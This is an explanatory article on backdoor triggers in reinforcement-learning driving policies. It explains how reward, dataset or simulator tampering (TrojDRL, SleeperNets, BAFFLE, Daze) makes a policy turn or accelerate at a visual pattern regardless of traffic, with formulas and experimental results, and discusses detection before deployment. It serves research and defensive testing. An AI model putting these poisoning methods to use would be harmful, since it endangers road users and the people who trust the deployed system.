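# Backdoor triggers in reinforcement-learning driving agents: how a visual pattern comes to force a turn, and how to test for it before deployment

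## What it means for a driving policy to have a triggered turn

A driving policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns a vehicle's sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has planted in the policy by tampering with its training. A vehicle with a backdoored policy drives normally until a certain pattern, object or event (the trigger) comes into view, then performs an action the tamperer chose in advance (the target action). Some researchers call a backdoor a "Trojan".

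*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Gu and colleagues, whose image classifier for street signs labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a yellow square sticker on it. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues extended the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, using agents that played Atari games. In a car, a left turn is an obvious target action to worry about because, where traffic keeps to the right, it takes the car across the oncoming lane.

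### A left turn across traffic

A car is waiting to turn left at a junction. It has no green arrow, so it must give way to an oncoming car that is 40 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, which will arrive in about three seconds. The driving policy holds the brake until the other car passes, then completes the turn. NVIDIA, which publishes driving models, lists unprotected turns like this one among the situations where risks commonly arise.

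A tester now fixes a printed pattern to a lamp post across the junction and runs the scene again. The oncoming car has the same speed and distance, and the pattern is not a sign in any highway code. A clean policy, trained for the same task without tampering, waits as before. A policy with a backdoor tied to the pattern steers left at once, into the path of the oncoming car. The policy would have made this turn anyway three seconds later, so an investigator reading the log could easily blame the crash on a misjudged gap.

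The policy receives an observation at each moment: a camera image, LiDAR distances (measured with laser pulses) and the car's own speed. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a small wheeled robot an 84-by-84-pixel image and 36 LiDAR distances. An observation doesn't capture the full state of the junction. For example, a motorcycle hidden behind the oncoming car is part of the state, but no sensor detects it. The printed pattern changes the observation without changing any of the dangers at the junction.

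For each observation, the policy outputs an action. Some policies choose from a short list (left, right, straight, stop), while others produce continuous values for steering and throttle. Many output probabilities, and the software samples the action from them.

During training, a reward function scores each step. Suppose, with numbers invented for the example, that each second of waiting costs 1 point, a completed turn earns 20 and a collision costs 100. The return is the sum of rewards from a moment onward, with later rewards discounted:

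G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, waiting three seconds and then turning gives a discounted return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20, or about 11.9, while turning at once gives −100.

The value of a situation is the expected return from it, averaged over the actions the policy might take. Suppose a half-trained policy turns at once one time in a hundred and otherwise waits for the gap. The value is then 0.99 × 11.9 − 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8. The advantage of an action is its own expected return minus that value. Kiourti and colleagues write this as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after action a in situation s. Waiting has an advantage of about +1.1 and turning at once about −110.8. The actor-critic methods they studied use the advantage directly in training to raise the probability of actions with a high advantage and lower the probability of the rest.

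*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines the whole driving task as a search for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. Such a policy doesn't need a written rule about oncoming traffic. It gives way because pulling out scored badly in training. On the road, a plain policy network maps observations to actions without consulting the reward or reassessing whether a turn is worth making.

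### Two conditions and three measurements

Write π for a clean policy, π⁺ for a backdoored one, s for an ordinary driving situation, a⁺ for the target action, and δ(s) for the same situation with the trigger added, a triggered state. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, give a backdoor two goals, which come to this:

- Without the trigger, near-normal driving: the average over s of |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)| is close to 0.
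- With the trigger, the target action: the average over s of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) is close to 1.

V(π, s) is the value of situation s under policy π in the untampered task, and π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) is the probability that the backdoored policy takes the target action in the triggered state. Both averages run over all situations. For the waiting car, the condition on the target action applies both on an empty road, where the turn does no harm, and on a road with a lorry ten metres away. Rathbun and colleagues write that the action should follow the trigger "irrespective of consequence".

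For a printed pattern, δ is an overlay. Kiourti and colleagues write it as (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ, where the mask m is 1 on the pixels the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is the pattern. The patch Huang and colleagues used in training covered 16 by 16 pixels, under 4% of the robot's image, and left the LiDAR distances unchanged.

*TrojDRL* adds a requirement that is easy to overlook. A clean policy should earn about the same return whether the trigger is there or not:

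|J(π, E) − J(π, Ẽ)| < ε

Here J is the expected return, E the ordinary environment, Ẽ the environment with the trigger in it, and ε a small tolerance. Without this check, a pattern that disrupts any policy, such as a glaring light, could pass for a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues also built backdoors with no fixed target action, which made the agent act almost at random, so a test that counts only left turns could miss them.

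Attack success rate measures how often the target action follows the trigger. For a policy that chooses from a fixed set of actions, it is the average probability of the target action over triggered states. A continuous steering command will almost never equal the target exactly, so Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, count a success when every component of the action is within 0.2 of the target. Huang and colleagues instead measure the share of trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after observing the patch. The two rates are not interchangeable, because 90% over states means that the policy commands a left turn at about nine in ten of the moments tested, while 90% over trials means that nine in ten approaches end in the turn.

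A car waiting to turn left will eventually turn anyway, so a clean policy also produces some left turns in triggered scenes. The attack success rate is therefore informative only over scenes in which a clean policy would wait, or when compared with the clean policy's own left-turn rate.

Benign return is the return that a backdoored policy earns when no trigger is present, and it is naturally compared with the return of a clean policy. In a simulated intersection task for a small robot, Rathbun and colleagues measured an average return of 238.4 for clean policies. One method of planting a backdoor came close to meeting both conditions, with an attack success rate of 92.3% and a benign return of 226.7. Another method had a success rate of 99.8%, but its benign return fell to 158.6, with a standard deviation of 137.7. An ordinary performance test would have a fair chance of catching such a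 policy.

A good benign return, however, is weak evidence that a policy has no backdoor. In the same experiments, backdoored policies on Hopper, a standard simulated robot task, had an average benign return of 2,321.5, compared with 2,085.4 for clean ones, with standard deviations of about 300 for both. Ashcraft and colleagues found a similar result in a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava. With one network design, backdoored agents reached the goal in 99% of ordinary episodes and clean agents in 98%. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agents walked into the lava 98% of the time.

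The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or records that someone tampered with, and it varies widely between experiments. For their fixed-action backdoors in Atari games, Kiourti and colleagues needed to tamper with 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Huang and colleagues altered 5% of the steps in the tampered stage of training. Ashcraft and colleagues ran two tampered environments alongside eight clean ones. Nobody can determine the poisoning rate from a finished policy. The rate affects how hard the tampering is to find in the training records, but a low rate does not imply a weak backdoor.

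### Other reasons why a car might turn

An evaluator who sees a car turn left just as a panel comes into view may be watching it obey a real sign, such as a white arrow on blue that makes the left turn compulsory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) counts reading street signs among the things that cameras contribute, and a policy that ignored signs would be unfit for the road. Unlike a triggered turn, this response is one that the developers know about and want, and it still depends on the traffic. A sound policy waits for a gap in traffic before turning as the sign requires, whereas a triggered turn happens whether or not there is a gap.

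An object's appearance is not enough to show whether it is a trigger, because a trigger can look like street furniture and a strange poster may not be a trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of an unexpected arrangement of traffic lights and road markings that mimics a nonexistent traffic rule. Ashcraft and colleagues focus on in-distribution triggers, which are made of things the policy encounters in ordinary operation.

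The panel may also carry an image that someone computed to push this kind of network towards a left turn. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example and have used such inputs to make untampered agents fail. According to Kiourti and colleagues, an adversarial example exploits a finished network in use, whereas a backdoor requires access to the training process or its data. *TrojDRL*'s requirement on clean policies is meant to distinguish the two. *BAFFLE* (2022) addresses the same problem in agents trained on stored datasets, including a simulated driving agent. An agent's return may fall under the trigger because the trigger disturbs the input or because it activates a backdoor.

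Showing the panel to separately trained clean policies helps the evaluator judge whether the suspect policy has a backdoor. If the clean policies also turn, the panel probably causes the turn without one. If they wait and the suspect policy turns, a backdoor becomes much more likely, but an image computed against the suspect network could produce the same result. Behaviour in front of one panel cannot fully distinguish these cases, so the evaluator also needs to know where the panel came from and what happened in training.

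A policy can also learn a bad rule without any tampering. Ashcraft and colleagues note that unwanted behaviour sometimes results simply from low-quality data or poor training practices. If a policy learned to turn left at orange posters because of some quirk in its simulator, it does not have a backdoor in the strict sense, because nobody with access to the training, such as a supplier or an employee, put the rule there. This distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to accept the policy, since it is as dangerous at a junction as a backdoored one.

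### Reinforcement learning in driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, which operates driverless cars commercially, uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train its driving system, rewarding or penalizing the system's actions, according to its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the network proposes before the car follows it. Waymo describes this layer as a hard backstop against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. A triggered turn would have to get past it. The post does not report testing the layer against a backdoored driving policy.

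NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning late in training. Its Alpamayo 2 Super model has open weights and a licence that allows commercial use, and NVIDIA expects vehicle makers to adapt it and distil it into smaller models for production cars. According to NVIDIA's guide to its training tool AlpaGym, the tool lets a model learn in simulation from the consequences of its own actions, with reward functions that the developer defines. Imitation is still more common. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes most training recipes for autonomous vehicles as open-loop, for example fine-tuning a model to match recorded driving.

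Research systems rely more on reinforcement learning. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trains a teacher policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then trains a camera-only planner to reproduce the teacher's driving, without human trajectories. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released agents that learned entirely from synthetic driving against copies of themselves and come near the best results on planning benchmarks. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

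No published experiment appears to have put a backdoored reinforcement-learning policy in control of a full-size car. Chen and colleagues produced sudden left turns in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, using the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. Two other groups tested robots indoors, in prepared rooms. Huang and colleagues used a printed patch on the floor to make a TurtleBot3, a small research robot, turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop. The attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the clean policy. In hardware tests by Rathbun and colleagues, a Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply left when the trigger was present, crashed and dropped the ball.

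## How training ties the turn to the pattern

Reinforcement learning changes a policy only by raising the probability of actions that scored better than expected and lowering the probability of those that scored worse. To make a car turn left at a printed pattern, an attacker therefore has to arrange the training so that turning left scores better than any other action whenever the pattern is in view. The attacker can do this by altering the rewards, the recorded actions or the simulator.

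### The update rule

Actor-critic methods train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of each situation, and it learns by moving its estimate towards the returns that followed. Kiourti and colleagues give the update for the policy's parameters θ (the numerical weights of its network) as:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

As before, J is the expected return, but E now stands for an average over the driving that the current policy produces, and α is the step size. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the probability of action a in situation s. The formula multiplies that direction by the advantage, which is its only information about whether the action was sensible. A negative advantage reverses the direction, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

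Suppose that a half-trained policy reaches the junction with the pattern on the lamp post, and that it chooses left there 20% of the time. Someone has altered the rewards so that left earns +1 in this triggered state and every other action earns −1. Counting only that one reward and ignoring whatever happens afterwards, the value and the advantages are:

V = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A(left) = 1 − (−0.6) = +1.6

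A(anything else) = −1 − (−0.6) = −0.4

Turning left did much better than the policy's average, so the update makes it more probable. Most policies that choose from a short list compute a score for each action and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. For these policies, with a step size of 1, the expected change in an action's score is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 for left and 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32 for the other actions together. If the policy has only two actions, its probability of turning left in the triggered state rises from 20% to 32%, 53%, 75%, 87% and 91% over five updates.

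If p is the probability of turning left, the push on the left turn's score is 2p(1 − p). The push is small when p is close to 1, because the policy already turns left almost every time, and when p is close to 0, because the policy rarely tries the turn and collects the reward. A policy that turns left in front of traffic only 1% of the time gets a push of about 0.02, a sixteenth of the push at 20%. Someone who can override the agent's actions during training can overcome this by forcing the turn. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own method succeeded less often when it could alter only observations and rewards, and attributes this to the advantage for the target action being updated less efficiently.

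The same network also keeps learning from the junction without the pattern, where the rewards are unaltered and pulling out in front of a car still has a large negative advantage. Its weights therefore have to make a left turn very probable when the pattern is present and very improbable in an almost identical image without it. The pattern is the only reliable difference between the two images, so the updates strengthen whatever parts of the network respond to it.

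### Why the other actions must score worse

Rewarding the left turn is not enough by itself if the car turns left and earns +1 in every triggered state. The critic's estimate for any scene with the pattern soon rises to 1, and the advantage of turning left falls to 1 − 1 = 0. Until then, training does push the policy toward the turn, with an advantage of 0.5 when the estimate is 0.5 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. After that, more of these states don't change the policy. Giving +1 for every action has the same effect, since the value is then 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and no action earns more than that.

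In the 2019 first version of their paper, Kiourti and colleagues explain that a triggered state must not have a high value, because every action in a high-valued state appears to lead to a good return. The tampering must therefore also produce triggered states in which the agent does something other than turn left and scores badly.

The gap between the rewards matters more than whether one of them is negative. If left earned +2 and everything else 0, the value would be 0.4 and the advantages would again be +1.6 and −0.4, because adding the same amount to every reward in a triggered state leaves the advantages within that state unchanged. Raising the rewards does give the agent more reason to reach triggered states, which can distort the policy's ordinary behaviour.

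For backdoors with no fixed target action, Kiourti and colleagues replaced the agent's choice with a random action whenever the trigger was present and deliberately gave all of these actions the same reward of +1. Planting such a backdoor took 80,000 to 320,000 tampered states, depending on the game, four to sixteen times as many as a backdoor with a fixed target action needed.

### The Atari experiments

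*TrojDRL* (Kiourti and colleagues, 2020) is the founding experiment for this kind of backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues had already planted backdoors in navigation policies with memory, but that ordinary inputs sometimes triggered them and the policies performed worse. *TrojDRL* was the first to plant a backdoor in an agent trained with a leading actor-critic algorithm without reducing the agent's performance.

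The experiment covered five Atari games: Breakout, Qbert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel grey square in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game happens. The researchers altered every 4,000th of the 80 million training states, 20,000 in all. In those states they added the square and set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. The resulting agents played as well as agents trained on unaltered states when the square was absent. When it was present, they took the target action 99% to 100% of the time.

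Kiourti and colleagues tried this with two levels of access. With less access, the attacker altered only the observations and rewards, which someone who supplies the training environment could do. With more access, the attacker also overrode the agent's actions, as a company that trains policies for clients could do. The table shows the average number of triggered states in a row before the agent lost a life.

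| Game | Actions, observations and rewards altered | Only observations and rewards altered | Clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 822 |
| Qbert | 34 | 35 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 274 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 664 |

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, and about 20 states pass between hits. The backdoored agents therefore tended to miss the next ball or the one after. Attackers with less access did almost as well in most of the games, so a company that trains its own policy on its own computers is still exposed if the environment came from someone else.

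The figures for Crazy Climber are less convincing, since the standard deviations are between 450 and 480 for the backdoored agents and 479 for the clean one. The scores show a clearer difference, as the clean climber gained 13,870 points on average before losing a life and the climbers with a fixed target action gained none. The trigger worked, but the forced action kept them from climbing and did not kill them quickly. The harm a backdoor does depends on what the target action leads to when it is forced.

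Several variants failed, all of them on Breakout:

- **Tampering bunched together.** Altering 20,000 consecutive states at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of training did not plant a working backdoor, although the same number spread evenly did.
- **Too much tampering.** With 1 million altered states, or 1.25% of the total, the agent failed to learn the game.
- **No negative reward.** When the researchers gave +1 for the target action but never −1 for the alternatives, the backdoor did not take hold, as the advantage calculation predicts.

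Forgetting probably explains some of the failures with bunched tampering. Cui and colleagues warn that continued training on clean data can erase a network's response to a trigger, so a trigger that appears only early in training may have no effect by the end. Forgetting does not explain why tampering with the last 20,000 states failed, because no clean training followed it. Kiourti and colleagues do not offer another explanation, but 20,000 states may have been too few to change the policy so much.

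The failure with 1 million states sets a rough upper limit on this kind of tampering. Each altered reward gives the agent false information about the game, and enough of them teach it to play badly, which an ordinary performance test would reveal.

### Where fixed rewards fall short

Atari games turned out to be unusually easy targets. For *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues repeated the *TrojDRL* method on six tasks with fixed positive and negative rewards and no overriding of actions, training three agents on each. It again worked almost perfectly on Breakout (99.8%) and Qbert (98.4%). The results on three simulated driving tasks were much weaker:

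| Task | Attack success rate | Standard deviation | Benign return, compared with a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 57.2% | 29.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 86.7% | 3.3% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 73.0% | 46.7% | 26.6% |

The large spread for Car Racing is consistent with the backdoor taking hold completely in two of the three agents and largely failing in the third, so the average of 73% may not describe any single agent. Because the benign return was also low, a buyer would probably have rejected these policies for bad driving without suspecting a backdoor.

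Fixed rewards fail in two ways, and Rathbun and colleagues demonstrate each with a small artificial task. The calculation above counted only the reward at the moment of the turn, but the algorithm also counts the discounted rewards that follow, so a bonus of 1 for turning may not outweigh a long run of good rewards from waiting. In the other task, the agent can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route is better in the unpoisoned version, but the slow one passes through more states in which the trigger might appear and give a bonus, so the agent learns to take the slow route. Rathbun and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the altered rewards to cancel future consequences, reached 100% on all six tasks.

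An attack's success also depends on how much of the training is altered. Cui and colleagues ran the *TrojDRL* method with only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps altered, about a tenth of the original rate. It still succeeded 99.4% of the time on Pong, but only 26.8% on Breakout, 35.3% on Qbert and 15.9% on Space Invaders. *BadRL* reached 100% on all four games at the same rate. It tampers only at moments when the target action would be especially damaging, and it uses a pattern computed so that ordinary training helps to preserve the response to it. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that poisoning below any known minimum rate is harmless, since a better method can succeed at a rate where an older one fails.

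A backdoor's high success rate in a game is also weak evidence that it will work on a physical machine. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a small wheeled robot, *TrojDRL* produced the target behaviour in only 34.5% of trials.

### Tampering with recorded driving

Many policies learn from stored records instead of live trial and error, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Each record contains an observation, the action taken and the reward that followed. Someone who supplies or labels the records can change all three without altering the training process.

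*BAFFLE* explains why adding the trigger to some records and lowering their rewards does not reliably implant a backdoor. The records contain mostly sensible actions, since a reasonable policy usually collected them. Lowering their rewards makes those actions less attractive when the trigger is present, but it doesn't make any particular bad action more attractive. At the junction, the policy would learn that waiting near the pattern earns a low reward, and it might then turn left, turn right or creep forward. Searching the dataset for low-reward actions does not help much either, because a low reward in data from a competent driver does not necessarily mean the action was bad.

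In *BAFFLE*, the tampered records instead pair the trigger with a harmful action and a high reward. The researchers found the harmful actions by training a second agent on the same data to earn as little reward as possible. The backdoor has no single target action, since the worst action varies by situation. Chen and colleagues also altered actions and rewards in recorded driving data, but their target action was a sudden left turn.

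*BAFFLE* tested nine learning algorithms on three simulated robots and one lane-keeping task in CARLA, a driving simulator. With 10% of the training records altered, performance without the trigger fell by 3.4% on average, and by only 0.7% in the driving task. When the trigger was present for 20 time steps, the return in the driving task fell by 47.4% on average. None of the nine algorithms was immune. The lowest poisoning rate *BAFFLE* tested was 10%, far above *TrojDRL*'s 0.025%, so the experiments do not show how little poisoning would have been enough.

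One of the nine algorithms, behavioural cloning, copies the recorded actions and does not use the rewards. On the Hopper robot, its return fell from 3,544 to 699 when the trigger was present for 20 steps. Altered actions alone can therefore plant a backdoor in a policy that learns by imitation. This matters for driving because training on recorded human driving is still more common than reinforcement learning, and a company might check only the rewards and miss the tampering.

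In *BAFFLE*, further training on clean data improved the backdoored agents' performance under the trigger by only 1.2% in the driving task and by at most 8.1% in any of the four tasks. How much a network forgets may depend on how firmly it learned the association, and *BAFFLE*'s agents had seen the trigger in a tenth of their data. An evaluator should not assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

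A supplier may not even need to edit any records. *Fox in the Henhouse* examines the common practice of training an agent alongside policies provided by someone else. In a driving simulator, these could be the policies that control the other cars. An outside policy makes only legitimate moves, but those moves shape the data the agent learns from. With 3% of the data corrupted this way, the attack's success rate peaked at over 90% and the agent's return fell by 80%.

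### A simulator that makes ignoring the pattern costly

All the methods that alter rewards require an attacker who can change them. In many projects, the simulator only receives the agent's action and returns the next scene, while the developer's own code computes the reward, so a dishonest simulator supplier can neither see nor change the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun and colleagues, shows that the supplier can still plant a backdoor, using a method called Daze.

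The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the scene. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns it to the ordinary scene. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its chosen actions with random ones for a while. Random driving scores poorly under almost any reward function, so the developer's unaltered reward code gives the agent low scores. The agent learns to avoid these scores by taking the target action whenever the trigger appears.

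The advantage calculation works just as before. In the junction example, waiting for the gap and then turning was worth about 11.9. Suppose that a spell of random steering and braking at the same spot is worth −30 on average, a figure invented for the example. An agent that turns left at the pattern gets the ordinary scene back, along with its value of 11.9. If it chooses left 20% of the time, then:

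V = 0.2 × 11.9 + 0.8 × (−30) ≈ −21.6

A(left) ≈ 11.9 + 21.6 = +33.5

A(anything else) ≈ −30 + 21.6 = −8.4

When the agent selects the left turn, the simulator returns the car undamaged to the junction without carrying out the turn. Training therefore never includes the crash that the same choice would cause on a real road.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in such a simulator only if it takes the target action in every triggered state and also behaves optimally in the honest task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best strategy, which is true of driving and of nearly any other task worth training for. The proof covers only optimal policies, which real training only approximates, so the measured success rates fall somewhat short of 100%.

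The experiments also support the idea that the agent learns the target action because the alternatives lower its return. On the Hopper robot, making the spells of random control eight times longer raised the success rate from 40.3% to 92.4%, while showing the trigger twice as often lowered it from 92.4% to 85.8%. The method also does not depend on the advantage formula. Daze reached 95.0% on Qbert and 90.1% on Breakout with deep Q-networks, which have no separate policy network and instead estimate the return of each action and pick the highest. Its success on Breakout fell to 74.1% when the trigger appeared less often in training.

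Two of the tasks used robots with a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. The trigger was a small plus-shaped object. In Intersection, a wheeled robot must let another robot cross before driving on, and the target action was to accelerate straight ahead. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, and the target action was to accelerate while turning left. In simulation, over five training runs, Daze's success rate was 93.2% on Waiter, close to the 92.3% already given for Intersection. An adapted version of *TrojDRL* reached 5.4% on Waiter and 65.5% on Intersection, even though it could alter the rewards and Daze could not.

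The backdoor somewhat reduced performance in ordinary use. The Waiter policies earned an average benign return of 392.7, 11% below the 441.3 for clean policies, and their results varied much more. A buyer with a clean policy for comparison might question the drop, but a buyer who has only the dishonest simulator to train in would not have one.

The researchers then moved the trained policies to physical robots and hung a plus sign cut from foam from the ceiling. In one Intersection run, the robot began to stop for the other robot, as it should, but when the plus sign came into view, it drove on and hit the other robot. In the Waiter crash already described, the Fetch robot swung left and dropped its ball. Its recorded speeds show that it turned almost only left when the trigger was present, whereas without the trigger it made varied small corrections to keep the ball balanced.

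Rathbun and colleagues, who presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, believe these are the first reinforcement-learning backdoors to carry over from a simulator to real robots. The speed recordings come from only two runs of each task, one with the trigger and one without, and the researchers report no success rate for the physical robots.

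## Why the policy turns whatever the traffic is doing

The network still receives the oncoming truck's pixels along with the pattern's. The policy turns anyway because, in a thoroughly planted backdoor, training gave the same reward for turning left at the pattern whether or not a truck was coming, so taking the truck into account could not increase the reward while the pattern was in view. If the tampering was less thorough, the truck still has some influence, and the policy turns in some scenes and waits in others.

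### A fixed bonus leaves the truck in the calculation

A reinforcement-learning algorithm credits an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, s′:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

An attacker who changes only the reward r leaves V(s′) alone, and V(s′) is where the truck counts. Suppose that turning in front of the truck leads to a crash worth −100, that waiting leads to a safe situation worth +50, and that γ is 0.99. The attacker pays +1 for turning left at the pattern and −1 for anything else:

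Q(turn) = 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98

Q(wait) = −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5

Waiting is far better, so the policy learns to wait even with the pattern in view. On an empty road, though, turning left may be only a slight detour that leads to a situation worth 49. The turn then scores 1 + 48.5 = 49.5 and beats waiting. A small fixed bonus therefore changes the decision only where the options are worth nearly the same.

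A larger bonus would help the attacker, and in this example rewards of ±75 would be enough to make turning into the truck score better than waiting. But in *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus works for every task. For any bonus c, they construct a task in which the target action earns c and nothing afterwards, while the alternative earns −c at once and c at every later step. The alternative is worth c/(1 − γ) − 2c, which is more than c whenever γ is above 2/3. With γ at 0.99, it is worth 98 times as much as the target action.

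### Cancelling the future

*SleeperNets* gets around this by subtracting the future from the reward. In a triggered state, the tampered reward is:

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The term 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the policy takes the target action and 0 if it does anything else. V(s′) is the value of the next situation in the tampered task, under the policy as it currently stands. Putting this reward into the formula for Q gives:

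Q(δ(s), a) = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′) = 1[a = a⁺]

The value of the triggered state is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take:

V(δ(s)) = Σₐ π(a | δ(s)) · 1[a = a⁺] = π(a⁺ | δ(s))

The value of a triggered state thus equals the probability of taking the target action there and doesn't depend on the truck. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a policy gets the highest possible value only by taking the target action every time.

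In the example, turning now scores 1 and waiting scores 0. To produce these scores, the tampering sets the reward for turning into the truck to 1 + 99 = 100, which offsets the crash's entire penalty, and the reward for waiting to −49.5. If the crash were worse, the tampered reward would be larger and turning would still score 1.

| Scene with the pattern in view | Turn, fixed rewards | Wait, fixed rewards | Turn, future cancelled | Wait, future cancelled |
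|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck approaching | −98 | 48.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty road, left is a slight detour | 49.5 | 48.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the policy turns left with probability p, turning has an advantage of 1 − p and waiting has an advantage of −p. Both advantages depend only on p, so training pushes the policy equally towards the turn in all scenes with the same p, whatever the traffic.

The policy must still respond normally to trucks when the pattern is absent. *SleeperNets* therefore also corrects the reward one step before each triggered state, so that the bonuses don't change the value of earlier states. Rathbun and colleagues prove that every state without the pattern then has the same value as in the original task. A policy that is optimal in the tampered task is also optimal in the original one, and it always takes the target action when the pattern appears.

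The proof rests on several assumptions:

- **The trigger never occurs naturally.** Otherwise the same observation would earn two conflicting rewards. Rathbun and colleagues say that the attack can still work if natural occurrences are rare enough.
- **Each triggered state comes from exactly one ordinary state.** A pattern large enough to hide the truck would break this assumption, because the scenes with and without the truck would look the same. Rathbun and colleagues report that the assumption causes no trouble in practice.
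- **The attacker knows V(s′) exactly.** In the experiments, the attacker estimated it from the rewards in the rest of a completed episode.
- **The policy sees the full state.** A real driving policy has only its sensors.

Like the proof for the dishonest simulator, the theorems cover only optimal policies.

### How well it worked in simulated driving

Rathbun and colleagues tested the method on three driving tasks. In Highway Merge, the car is supposed to move left to make room for a vehicle entering the highway, but the target action was to merge right. In Car Racing, it was to turn right, which can easily spin the car in a left-hand bend. In Safety Car, it was to accelerate.

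| Task | Success, *SleeperNets* | Success, fixed rewards | Normal return kept, *SleeperNets* | Normal return kept, fixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% | 81.3% |

To measure success, the researchers recorded episodes without the trigger, then added it to every observation and calculated the probability of the target action. A score of 100% on Highway Merge means the policy would have merged right at every moment of those drives, whatever the other cars were doing, though the score does not measure crashes.

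These results support the theory less strongly than they first appear to. The researchers varied how much future reward the tampered reward cancelled, from none to all of it, and list the outcomes in their appendix. Car Racing gives the clearest evidence. With the larger of the two bonuses tested, success rose from 22.3% with no cancelling to 73.7% with half and 100% with all of it. The table's figures for Safety Car come from runs with no cancelling, and the same seems true of Highway Merge. The Highway Merge runs used fixed rewards of 30 or 40, which are very large for a task where a whole episode normally earns about 15. When the researchers cut the bonus to 10, success was 83.5% without cancelling and 99.3% with it. With a bonus of 5, it was about 30% either way.

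The older fixed-reward method did much worse on Highway Merge with a bonus of 40, although *SleeperNets* succeeded with rewards of the same size and no cancelling. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since *SleeperNets* tampers with an episode only after seeing all of it. The fixed-reward method could exceed 90% success on this task, but only by tampering with 2.5% of the steps and losing 11% of the normal return. A version of *BadRL* with a hand-made pattern succeeded 0.2% of the time, probably because, as Rathbun and colleagues suggest, the highly damaging moments it targets are rare in Highway Merge.

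### When the rewards must stay within normal limits

The reward of 100 for a crash is possible only if rewards are not limited, and many training programs clip or rescale them to a narrow range. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison but kept every altered reward between the lowest and highest that the task had given so far. On Highway Merge, the success rate of *SleeperNets* fell to 1.5%, even though the attacker could tamper with 10% of the steps. On Safety Car it was 87.0%. The fixed-reward method's success rates were 1.2% on Highway Merge and 54.0% on Safety Car.

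A small task from the same paper explains the collapse. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 99 when γ is 0.99. The target action ends the episode and gives no reward. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker can raise the target action's reward to at most 1, which is far less than 99. The agent's choice therefore depends again on what happens after the action, as it did in the truck example with fixed rewards of ±1.

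The attack results differed between tasks because a single action matters more in some than in others. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without harm, and every method succeeded at least 99% of the time. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Safety Car was fairly easy to attack because the car accelerates weakly, so one wrong step does little harm. In Highway Merge, a crash ends the episode, and the car loses all later rewards. The task's rewards are also never negative, so an attacker cannot penalise the policy for ignoring the trigger. The researchers note that a task's design might offer some protection against backdoors.

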